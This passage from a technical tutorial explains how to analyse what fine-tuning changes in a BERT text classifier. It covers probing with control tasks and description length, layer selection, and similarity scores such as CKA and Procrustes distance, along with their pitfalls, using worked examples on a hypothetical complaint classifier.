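A probe can be accurate because the activations represent the property or because the probe has memorised which words go with which answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. In their control task, the probe predicts a random label assigned to each word in the vocabulary, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the control task.

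In the complaint data, suppose that the property is whether a message is about an electronic product, and that the messages mention 200 different products. For the control task, the analyst tosses a coin for each product and labels every message about it accordingly. Two probes might then score as follows:

| Probe | Real property | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90% | 62% | 28 points |
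| With a hidden layer | 92% | 88% | 4 points |

The second probe is slightly more accurate, but its accuracy is much weaker evidence because it can learn almost any assignment of labels to products. The control task requires test messages about products that also occur in the probe's training messages, because a label assigned by coin toss can't be predicted for a product the probe hasn't seen.

Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast when they predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model older than BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Penalising large weights and training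 on fewer sentences also raised selectivity in some settings. Dropout, then the usual way of restraining such probes, did not raise it consistently.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer retains more information about which word is present, and that probes use it. If so, the first layer's small lead in accuracy doesn't show that it represents parts of speech better.

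Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe, because a probe can easily memorise words that the activations clearly identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem when testing a method that gives the language model the probing task as a prompt. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap, its selectivity, would rank it as the least selective probe in the comparison, but the study's other experiments suggested the opposite. Selectivity is safest for comparing different probes on the same activations.

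For properties of whole texts, studies often shuffle the labels at random among the examples. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did this ten times and averaged the results. A probe trained on shuffled labels scores near chance on new texts, because nothing it memorises applies to them. Subtracting this score from the accuracy with the true labels corrects for chance but doesn't measure how much the probe can memorise.

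A more demanding version shuffles labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed activations from successive positions in a model's written reasoning to predict whether inserting them into another run would succeed. Success was more common at early positions, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations from the same position, which let the control probes use position too. All 50 probes at the layers the study focused on still beat their controls. In the complaint data, shuffling labels within each topic would similarly show whether a probe depends on topic.

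None of these controls helps with Falcon, because "names Falcon" is itself an arbitrary label attached to a single word. The useful comparisons for Falcon are with Comet and with the twin classifiers, for which Falcon predicted nothing.

### Description length: how hard the property is to learn

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even though one needed 100 examples and the other 10,000. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn this difference into a number of bits. They imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. For the first block neither side knows anything useful, so with $K$ possible labels each one costs $\log_2 K$ bits. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on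 everything sent so far, and continue in the same way. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so good predictions make labels cheap. With blocks ending at examples $t_1, \dots, t_S$, the total is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j\mid x_j),$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples.

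Suppose there are 1,600 texts and a property with two values. The table gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that probes assign to the correct label in each block, first with activations A and then with activations B.

| Block | Probability, A | Bits, A | Probability, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.50 | 100.0 | 0.50 | 100.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.80 | 32.2 | 0.55 | 86.2 |
| 201–400 | 0.90 | 30.4 | 0.65 | 124.3 |
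| 401–800 | 0.95 | 29.6 | 0.80 | 128.8 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.95 | 59.2 | 0.95 | 59.2 |
| Total | | 251.4 | | 498.5 |

The probes for A and B are equally good by the last block, so comparing their final accuracy would miss the difference. The description length for B is twice that for A because the property is harder to extract from B's activations. Sending the labels without a probe would take 1,600 bits, so A compresses them by a factor of 6.4 and B by a factor of 3.2. Description length grows with the number of texts, so lengths are comparable only for the same texts and labels.

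Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with a large probe:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Thousands of bits, real task | Thousands of bits, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the description length, in bits, was 1.7 times as long for the random labels. Description length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. The probe was more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 with one seed and less accurate with another, but the ranking by description length was the same for all five seeds.

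Description length also separates trained models from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings and randomised everything above them. In a second part-of-speech experiment, probes on layer 1 scored 97.8% with the trained model and 95.7% with the randomised one, while the labels took 192,000 and 294,000 bits respectively to encode. One exception came from a second way of calculating description length, which directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. It slightly favoured the randomised model on layer 2 for recognising when two phrases refer to the same thing, although the block method favoured the trained model.

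### Which layer and which vector to probe

Many studies probe only the last layer, but two large studies from November 2026 show that probing elsewhere often works better in pretrained models. Odonnat and colleagues fitted more than 144,000 linear probes on vision and language models. In nine language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the best place to probe was usually the second normalisation inside a layer, whose output feeds the MLP block. Probing it at 60% depth raised average accuracy over 24 classification tasks by 2.4 points compared with probing the final residual stream. This fixed choice recovered 86% of the gain from the best place in each model, which they call an oracle because finding it required the test results.

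This recommendation does not apply directly to BERT, which normalises the residual stream itself. BERT's MLP block takes that stream as its input, so there is no separate normalised copy to probe.

In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) studied 25 pretrained models, including BERT and several of its relatives, on 13 data sets. The best layer depended strongly on pooling. It was in the first third of the network in 61.1% of runs with mean pooling, but late in the network in 66.8% of runs with the [CLS] activation. This fits the gradual movement of information from the words to [CLS]. For encoders, the best layer beat the last by 3.0 points on average, again with the layer chosen by its results.

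Both studies looked for the most useful activations in models that had not been fine-tuned for the task, so the depths they preferred don't apply to a fine-tuned classifier. Fine-tuning moves task information towards the layer that feeds the classification head. In a small vision experiment by Odonnat and colleagues, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers after fine-tuning. An analyst of a BERT classifier should therefore probe every layer, using both [CLS] and the mean over tokens. If a probe can recover a property from the mean at layer 3 but not from [CLS] until layer 9, the property was probably encoded at other token positions in the layers between.

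### From readable to used

Even if the probes detect Falcon in the [CLS] activation at layer 12 with 95% accuracy, the classifier may not use the name. Ravichander and colleagues tested whether probe accuracy shows that a network uses a property, using their sentence-pair networks. Besides the training set with only past-tense verbs, they built one in which every subject was singular and one in which every object was. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent, first for networks trained on equally large samples of ordinary data and then for networks trained on data in which the property was constant and therefore useless for the task. Guessing would give 50%.

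| Network | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| Recurrent, average state | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| Recurrent, maximum | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| Recurrent, last state | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

Making the property useless lowered probe accuracy by at most 2.6 points, and in two of the twelve comparisons accuracy rose slightly. Memorised words can't explain the results, because the words that carried the property in the probe's test set did not occur in its training set. Pretrained word vectors explain much of the results. But probe accuracy was still between 60% and 71% in networks that started from random vectors, and it was about the same whether or not the property was useful.

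In the team's experiment with artificial strings, the probe detected an irrelevant letter that appeared in only half of the training strings. A lack of variation in training therefore can't explain this result, as it might for tense in a network trained only on past-tense sentences. Narrower networks retained less information about the letter while doing the main task equally well, which suggests that networks keep useless information when they have spare capacity. BERT-base has 768 coordinates at every token for a decision that may need only one direction. Ravichander and colleagues did not test transformers, so their results don't show how much irrelevant information BERT retains, but they do show that a successful probe doesn't establish that the network uses the property.

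Ravichander and colleagues point out that an unsuccessful probe can be more informative than a successful one. If well-trained probes of several kinds can't find a property in the [CLS] activation at layer 12, the head is unlikely to be using it, since that vector is the head's only input.

Probing can still help predict what a classifier will use. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) studied cases where two features compete. The target feature always gives the right label, while the spurious feature usually occurs with it in training but does not reliably predict the label. They expected models to prefer the feature that is easier to extract, and measured ease of extraction by description length.

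In the first experiment, a small network classified sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, the two features had similar description lengths, and the network learned to rely on the target once 0.1% of the training sequences contained a 2 without a 1. When the target was that the first number equals the last, its description length was about a thousand times longer, and the network kept relying on the number 2 even when a large share of the training data contradicted it.

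They then fine-tuned BERT and other models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. One target feature, for instance, was that the verb agrees with its subject, and a spurious feature paired with it was that the sentence begins with one of a few words, such as "often". There were 20 such data sets of 2,000 training sentences. Lovering and colleagues varied the share of sentences that had the spurious feature without the target, from none to half. For each data set they recorded the smallest share at which the fine-tuned model classified almost perfectly. They compared it with the ratio

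$$\frac{\text{description length of the spurious feature}}{\text{description length of the target feature}},$$

which is high when the target is the easier of the two to extract. The higher the ratio, the less contrary evidence the models needed. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the work to a different kind of fine-tuning and, as its title indicates, found the same tendency.

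These results are compatible with those of Ravichander and colleagues because the two teams tested different things. Ravichander and colleagues probed trained networks for properties that could not help with the label. Lovering and colleagues compared two features that both predicted the label, and measured before fine-tuning how easily the model could learn each one. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports both effects across several architectures. Its models relied more on the feature that was easier to decode before training, sometimes even when the other was more predictive. Training suppressed the features that the models did not use, but many remained partly decodable.

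Lovering and colleagues note that they did not establish that ease of extraction causes a model to rely on a feature. They also let the whole model adapt when they measured description length, so a linear probe on frozen activations may predict reliance less well. Their data were sentences generated from templates, with one spurious feature each. For an ordinary classifier, an analyst can sensibly use the result to rank the cues it might rely on. The analyst lists cues that predict the label in the training data, measures each one's description length in pretrained BERT, and starts with the cues that are much easier to extract than the property the label is supposed to capture. Finding out whether the finished classifier uses them requires experiments that alter the activations, for example by concept erasure, which removes the information a linear probe can read.

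### Errors and their symptoms

Picking the best layer on the test set inflates the result even when all layers are equally good. Suppose probes on 13 layers all have a true accuracy of 0.85 and the test set has 969 texts, which gives a standard error of 0.0115. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 13 measured accuracies would average about 0.869, which is 1.67 standard errors too high. In practice the inflation is smaller because the layers share the same test texts, but it is still large enough to make one layer look better than the others when they are all equally good. Choosing the layer on the validation set and then using the test set once avoids this problem.

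| Error | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Picking the best layer or $\lambda$ on the test set | The winning layer loses its lead on fresh texts |
| Standardising with the test texts included | Accuracy drops when the means come from the training part alone |
| Putting versions of one message on both sides of the split | Accuracy drops when the analyst splits by message |
| Saving the wrong token or layer | A [CLS] probe at entry 0 beats guessing |
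| Leaving the classes unbalanced | Accuracy is close to the share of the most common class |
| Letting the property coincide with the label | The Falcon probe fails on messages that name Falcon but aren't complaints |
| Stopping the probe's training too early | With $K$ equally common classes, the training loss is still near $\ln K$ |
| Using too powerful a probe | Accuracy on the control task is nearly as high as on the real one |
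| Regularising too weakly in the small early blocks | The description length exceeds that of sending the labels without a probe |
| Crediting fine-tuning with what was already there | Probes on pretrained or randomly initialised BERT do equally well |
| Treating separately trained networks as layers of one model | Each point on the curve comes from a different set of weights |
| Taking "readable" to mean "used" | The probe succeeds, but swapping Falcon for Comet leaves the logits unchanged |

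## Measuring how much fine-tuning changed each layer

A probe tests for one property at a time, so it can miss changes that the analyst didn't think to look for. A similarity score compares whole sets of activations instead. The analyst runs the same $n$ texts through pretrained BERT and the fine-tuned classifier, then stores the pooled activations from the same layer of each in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per text and 768 columns. The score summarises the difference between the tables as a single number, and calculating it at every layer shows how the amount of change varies with depth.

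### Linear CKA and Procrustes distance

Both of the scores used here start by centring the data, which means subtracting each column's mean. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed linear CKA (centred kernel alignment):

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. We can also calculate linear CKA by taking the dot product between every pair of texts' activations within each model. These products form an $n\times n$ table, and linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two models' tables. It is 1 when the tables are proportional. Rotating either model's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change the score, but stretching one coordinate more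 than another does.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted the score to change when activations are stretched. They proved that a score unaffected by every invertible linear transformation can't distinguish between sets of activations with at least as many coordinates as inputs. They also trained ten copies of an image classifier from different random starts and matched each layer of one copy to the most similar layer of another. The match was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time with linear CKA and at most 15.1% of the time with SVCCA, an older score based on correlations.

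Procrustes distance is more literal. It divides each centred table by its norm, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the distance that remains:

$$\Delta_P=\min_R\lVert \hat X-\hat Y R\rVert_F=\sqrt{2-2\,\lVert \hat X^\top\hat Y\rVert_*}.$$

Here $R$ ranges over rotations and reflections, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The distance is 0 when the two sets differ only by rotation and scale, and is at most $\sqrt2\approx1.41$.

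Suppose a model with two coordinates gives four texts the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and fine-tuning doubles the first coordinate. Both sets already have mean zero, and

$$X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The scores are therefore

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{16+4}{\sqrt8\,\sqrt{68}}\approx0.86,\qquad \Delta_P=\sqrt{2-2\cdot\frac{4+2}{2\sqrt{10}}}\approx0.32,$$

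where 2 and $\sqrt{10}$ are the norms of $X$ and $Y$. The change measured by CKA is usually written as $1-\text{CKA}$, here 0.14, so the two scores are on different scales.

If fine-tuning instead rotated all four points by 90 degrees, CKA would be 1 and the Procrustes distance 0, although every activation would have moved. Without the rotation step, the distance would be 1.41. A head trained on the original activations would fail on the rotated ones, so a perfect similarity score doesn't mean the two layers are interchangeable. Fine-tuned BERT starts with the same axes as pretrained BERT, so the distance without the rotation step is worth calculating too.

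### BERT's top layers change most

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks: MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another), SQuAD (finding the passage of a text that answers a question) and dependency parsing (linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically). They used representational similarity analysis, which is related to CKA. For 5,000 tokens, they calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of activations in each model, then correlated the two models' tables of similarities. They also repeated BERT's pretraining three times and averaged the results.

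Fine-tuning changed the top layers most and the layers nearest the input hardly at all on all three tasks. Fine-tuning on MNLI, the only task with a classification head on the [CLS] token, changed the model least. Its second-to-last layer still had a similarity of 0.84 to the pretrained model's. The SQuAD model stayed close to the pretrained one through layer 7 and then diverged sharply, while the parsing model began to diverge at layers 4 and 5. Freezing layers during training gave consistent results. Accuracy on MNLI fell noticeably only when the frozen layers included the last two, while SQuAD needed more than three trainable layers.

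The MNLI and SQuAD models differed much more from pretrained BERT on texts from their own task than on Wikipedia sentences. An analyst who measures change only on general text may therefore underestimate it, so the test texts should include some like those in the fine-tuning data.

In *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) used SVCCA on the 24-layer BERT-large and found a similar profile for three classification tasks. They also put the pretrained weights back into the fine-tuned model one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the final activations. Restoring any layer up to about layer 10 changed them little.

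This second experiment addresses a weakness of all such profiles. They show where the activations differ most, which need not be where fine-tuning changed the computation most. The activation after layer 12 reflects changes in all 12 layers, because each layer works on the output of the one before. A profile could therefore rise with depth even if fine-tuning changed every layer's weights to the same degree.

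### Billa's 240 runs

Merchant and colleagues suggested that optimisation might explain part of the pattern, since the layers closest to the loss may receive the largest updates. Billa (2026) tested this explanation on a much larger set of models in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*. The study covers 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models, from BERT-base to decoders with 6.9 billion parameters, including two models that aren't transformers.

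Billa passed 290 inputs about mathematics and relations through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the activations over tokens. The main analysis used Procrustes distance and linear CKA at seven depths, from 10% to 100% of the way through the network. A straight line fitted to the seven values summarised each profile:

$$\Delta(d)=\alpha d+\beta.$$

Here $d$ is the relative depth, and a positive slope $\alpha$ means that change tends to increase towards the output.

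The main comparison covers 190 runs trained in five ordinary ways, such as updating all weights or freezing the bottom half of the layers. Both scores gave a positive slope in 189 of them. The other run, of CodeGen, a decoder model for program code, had slopes of −0.03 and −0.02. Repeating the BERT measurements with 290 Wikipedia sentences did not change the ranking of the training objectives by slope.

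However, a positive slope doesn't always mean a steady rise. The table shows Procrustes distances for some of Billa's runs on BERT-base and Pythia-160m, a 12-layer decoder. SimCSE is a training objective that pulls together two versions of a sentence's activation and pushes apart the activations of different sentences. "Equal-step" refers to the control experiment described below.

| Run | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
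|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, masked words, standard | 0.066 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.243 | 0.330 |
| BERT, masked words, equal-step | 0.292 | 0.307 | 0.314 | 0.363 | 0.410 | 0.452 | 0.512 |
| BERT, SimCSE, equal-step | 0.509 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| Pythia, SimCSE, standard | 0.132 | 0.979 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.14 | 0.571 |
| Pythia, next word, equal-step | 0.373 | 0.805 | 0.956 | 0.881 | 0.767 | 0.702 | 0.479 |

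BERT's profile in the first row rises at every step. But when Billa trained Pythia with SimCSE, its activations changed about twice as much in the middle of the network as at the end. That run still counts among the 189 because its fitted slope is 0.418.

### Do larger updates near the output explain the slope?

Training computes each layer's update by working backwards from the loss, and the updates can shrink along the way. In Billa's equal-step control, every layer changes by the same proportion of its own size. After each training step, the program rescales the update $\Delta W_\ell$ of each layer:

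$$W_\ell\leftarrow W_\ell+\tau\,\frac{\lVert W_\ell\rVert}{\lVert\Delta W_\ell\rVert}\,\Delta W_\ell,\qquad \tau=0.001.$$

A layer whose weights have a norm of 50, for example, moves by exactly 0.05 at every step. The direction of the update stays the same. If larger updates near the output fully explained the slope, it should disappear.

In BERT it didn't, but in Pythia it mostly did:

| Model | Training objective | Slope, standard | Slope, equal-step |
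|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Masked words | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| BERT-base | Masked spans | 0.234 | 0.239 |
| BERT-base | SimCSE | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| BERT-base | Barlow Twins | 0.639 | 0.666 |
| Pythia-160m | Next word | 0.131 | −0.000 |
| Pythia-160m | Masked spans | 0.179 | 0.018 |
| Pythia-160m | SimCSE | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| Pythia-160m | Barlow Twins | 0.283 | −0.236 |

(Barlow Twins, like SimCSE, trains a model to give similar activations to two versions of a text.)

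The BERT result rules out larger updates as the only cause of the slope, but they may still contribute considerably. The control increased the change at every depth. On the masked-word task, the change grew by a factor of 4.4 at the first depth measured but only 1.6 at the last. Under standard training, the last layer had changed five times as much as the first depth, compared with 1.75 times as much under the control. The slope hardly moved because it measures the absolute difference between early and late layers, not the ratio.

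BERT's SimCSE slope is even less informative. With equal steps, most of the rise comes between the first two depths, and the profile then stays almost flat, not far below the maximum of 1.41. Pythia's slope on the next-word task is also uninformative, since it is zero although the profile rises to a peak at 40% depth and then falls.

Within each BERT layer, the MLP block reads the stream after the attention block has added its output, whereas in Pythia both blocks read the same input. Across five models of up to about 350 million parameters, the slope stayed positive under the control in 10 of 12 cases for models built like BERT and in 3 of 8 for those built like Pythia (2 of 8 by Billa's count, which doesn't treat Pythia's near-zero 0.018 as positive). The pattern didn't hold in larger models. On the next-word task, the equal-step slope for OPT, a decoder with blocks in sequence, was 0.296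 at 125 million parameters but 0.099 at 1.3 billion, while Pythia's rose from zero to 0.265 at 1.4 billion. Billa therefore treats the arrangement of blocks as one influence among several and doesn't claim to have found the mechanism.

### How closely these runs resemble training a classifier

None of Billa's runs added a new classification head; every training objective used either the head from pretraining or no head. Adding a new head could produce a different profile of change across layers, because the first updates to the rest of the model would depend partly on the head's random starting weights.

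The run most similar to training a classifier used BERT's next-sentence task, in which the model makes a two-way decision from the [CLS] token. Its average slope was 1.089, the steepest of BERT's five objectives. However, the pretrained head predicted "next" for 88% of the inputs when the correct share was 50%, and Billa attributes the steep slope largely to correcting this bias. Billa did not run the equal-step control on this task.

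Merchant and colleagues and Hao and colleagues did train new heads, and they also found the most change near the output, so this part of the pattern has support for actual classifiers. No one has tested whether it would hold with equal steps in a classifier. An analyst who wants to run the control should put the new head in its own group and train it normally, because Billa's program puts any head in the same group as the embeddings, whose much larger weights would determine the group's step size.

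Another difference is that Billa averaged activations over tokens, while a BERT classifier's head receives only the [CLS] activation. The average and the [CLS] activation can change by different amounts, because fine-tuning can change the information that attention moves to [CLS] without greatly changing the other tokens' activations.

### Full and low-memory fine-tuning of protein models

Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning methods on labelled tasks in *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models*. They used transformers that treat a protein as a text and its amino acids as tokens, and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict properties such as brightness, stability and solubility. They either updated all the weights or used QLoRA, which stores the pretrained weights at 4 bits each, freezes them, and trains only small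 added matrices. QLoRA cut peak memory use by 63% on average, and many combinations of model and task kept more than 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

Linear CKA was calculated at every layer for each pair among the pretrained, fully fine-tuned and QLoRA models, using three seeds. Both methods left the early layers of nearly all models very similar to the pretrained ones and changed the middle and late layers more. QLoRA's changes were broadly similar but smaller. Billa's BERT runs on the masked-word task fit this pattern. Training small added matrices with unquantised weights changed the activations by 0.043 at the first depth and 0.308 at the last, compared with 0.088 and 0.344 for training all weights at a uniform rate.

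Analysts should measure each model's profile because some protein models are exceptions. In Ankh Base, full fine-tuning and QLoRA produced substantially different activations in the early and middle layers, but the activations converged in the final ones. In the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, the two methods produced nearly identical activations at all layers for solubility but much more different ones for brightness.

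Differences in learning rate and weight precision complicate the comparison between full fine-tuning and QLoRA. The larger models tended to need a learning rate about ten times lower for full fine-tuning than for QLoRA. QLoRA also stores weights at 4 bits, which changes the activations slightly before any training. Measuring the activations of a quantised model without fine-tuning would show how much of the difference comes from rounding.

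### How the scores mislead

**Too few inputs.** *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses a bias in standard CKA, which approaches 1 even for unrelated random data as the number of coordinates grows relative to the number of inputs. For unrelated activations, the expected score is roughly

$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{D}{n+D},\qquad D=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

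Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. The participation ratio $D$ estimates how many directions the activations effectively occupy. It equals 768 if the activations vary equally along all directions and is usually far smaller in trained networks.

| Inputs | Chance score, $D=768$ | Chance score, $D=20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 290 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 0.13 | 0.004 |
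| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.002 |

Procrustes distance has the same problem, because a rotation in 768 dimensions can closely align two small sets of points even if they are unrelated.

Much of the bias in CKA comes from the diagonals of the two tables of dot products. A text's dot product with itself is never negative in either model, so the diagonals agree whatever the models compute. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses an estimator that sets them to zero. With $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the two tables after this step and $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones, it replaces $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$ by

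$$H(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1}{n-2}\right],$$

and the score becomes $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. This version can be slightly negative. A simple further check is to shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that the texts no longer correspond, and confirm that the score drops to about zero.

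The score should also be stable across samples of texts. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA between image models stabilised at about 10,000 images, a result confirmed by redrawing the sample 500 times. An analyst can redraw a sample of texts in the same way and report the spread of the scores.

**A few dominant coordinates.** CKA gives directions with large variance far more weight. If $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the principal patterns of the two sets of activations across texts, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ the variances that go with them, Kornblith and colleagues show that

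$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

If a direction shared by both models has ten times the standard deviation of another, it counts 10,000 times as much, compared with 100 times as much in Procrustes distance.

Suppose 767 of BERT's coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and the last has 20. Fine-tuning leaves the large coordinate alone and replaces all the others with unrelated values. With plenty of inputs,

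$$\text{CKA}=\frac{400^2}{400^2+767}\approx0.995,\qquad \Delta_P=\sqrt{2-2\cdot\frac{400}{400+767}}\approx1.15.$$

Going by CKA, almost nothing would seem to have changed, but the Procrustes distance is close to its maximum. A low participation ratio is a warning sign of this disagreement, and here $D$ is only 8.5. Standardising every coordinate before scoring reduces the CKA to 0.001.

Billa's results show signs of the same effect. A Procrustes distance of about 0.26 goes with a CKA change of 0.053 in one BERT run, but only 0.001 in one OPT run. Averaged over runs, the final layer accounts for all of OPT's CKA change to three decimal places. In OPT's standard next-word run, though, the final layer accounts for 56% of the Procrustes distance summed over the seven depths. How concentrated the change appears at the output therefore depends heavily on which score is used.

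In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took an image classifier's last-layer activations for 10,000 images and moved one class further from the rest, in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA fell towards 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered activations with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's activations far enough also lowered CKA.

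Fine-tuning naturally moves classes apart, so this problem is likely to affect text classifiers. Imagine activations that vary equally in 20 directions. Training moves all complaints by +3 standard deviations along one direction and all other messages by −3, and changes nothing else. If the labels are balanced and unrelated to the original activations, CKA drops to

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{20}\,\sqrt{19+10^2}}\approx0.41,$$

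and the Procrustes distance rises to 0.58. The score makes it look as if training had reorganised the layer, when it only strengthened the label along one direction. To check for this, the analyst subtracts from each activation the average for its label and scores what remains. In this example the CKA returns to 1.

Davari and colleagues also trained a network to produce CKA values of their choosing while keeping its outputs the same. Making all its layers as dissimilar as possible lowered accuracy only from 85.9% to 85.4%. When they made the chart of similarities between layers resemble a Christmas tree, accuracy was 85.5%. These experiments show that a network's accuracy places few limits on its CKA scores. They don't show that typical scores are wrong, because ordinary training doesn't aim at any particular CKA.

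Other factors can also lower CKA without a meaningful difference. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise can lower the CKA between otherwise identical activations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicated features can push CKA towards zero for models that compute the same function. High scores can also be misleading. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of a trained network, an untrained one and one that had memorised random labels, even though the filters in those layers looked completely different.

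They recommend using several measures, including Procrustes distance. The two scores also help to catch programming errors, because for $n$ inputs

$$\text{CKA}\ \ge\ \frac{(1-\Delta_P^2/2)^2}{n-1}.$$

Billa's table for BERT with Barlow Twins and equal steps lists a CKA change of 1.00 and a Procrustes distance of 0.861 at 75% depth. With 290 inputs, that distance requires a CKA of at least 0.0014, so the change can't round to 1.00. The CKA calculation probably failed in that run. This doesn't affect the slopes given above, which come from Procrustes distances.

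### Scoring the complaint classifier

For the complaint classifier, the analyst compares each of the five trained copies with pretrained BERT at layers 1 to 12, once using the [CLS] activation and once using the mean over tokens. Layer 0 has no [CLS] score because its [CLS] vector is the same for every input, so centring turns it into zeros and both formulas divide by zero. The 10,000 inputs are enough for a stable estimate, but any resampling should keep both versions of a message together.

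The five copies also form ten pairs, and scoring each pair shows how much the activations differ between runs on the same data. Hao and colleagues found that the distance between two models fine-tuned with different seeds grows with depth, much like the distance from the pretrained model. If two copies of the complaint classifier differ from each other at layer 12 nearly as much as they differ from pretrained BERT, much of the change at that layer is specific to each run. The copies trained on shuffled labels give another profile for comparison.

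The scores are less suited to finding the planted shortcut. Falcon may shift the [CLS] activation along a single direction, perhaps the same one that separates complaints from other messages. That shift would be a small part of the total change, so close agreement between the shortcut classifiers and their twins would be weak evidence that training on Falcon had no effect on the activations.

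## Finding what fine-tuning changed and what it kept

A similarity score measures how much fine-tuning changed a layer, but not what it changed. The classes may have moved apart, or a probe may no longer detect a property it could detect before. To find out, an analyst can describe where the texts with each label lie in activation space and run the same probes before and after fine-tuning.

### Where the classes lie

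Suppose a model with two coordinates processes four messages, two of them about delivery:

| Message | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, delivery | (1, 3) | (4, 1) |
| Complaint, other topic | (1, −3) | (4, −1) |
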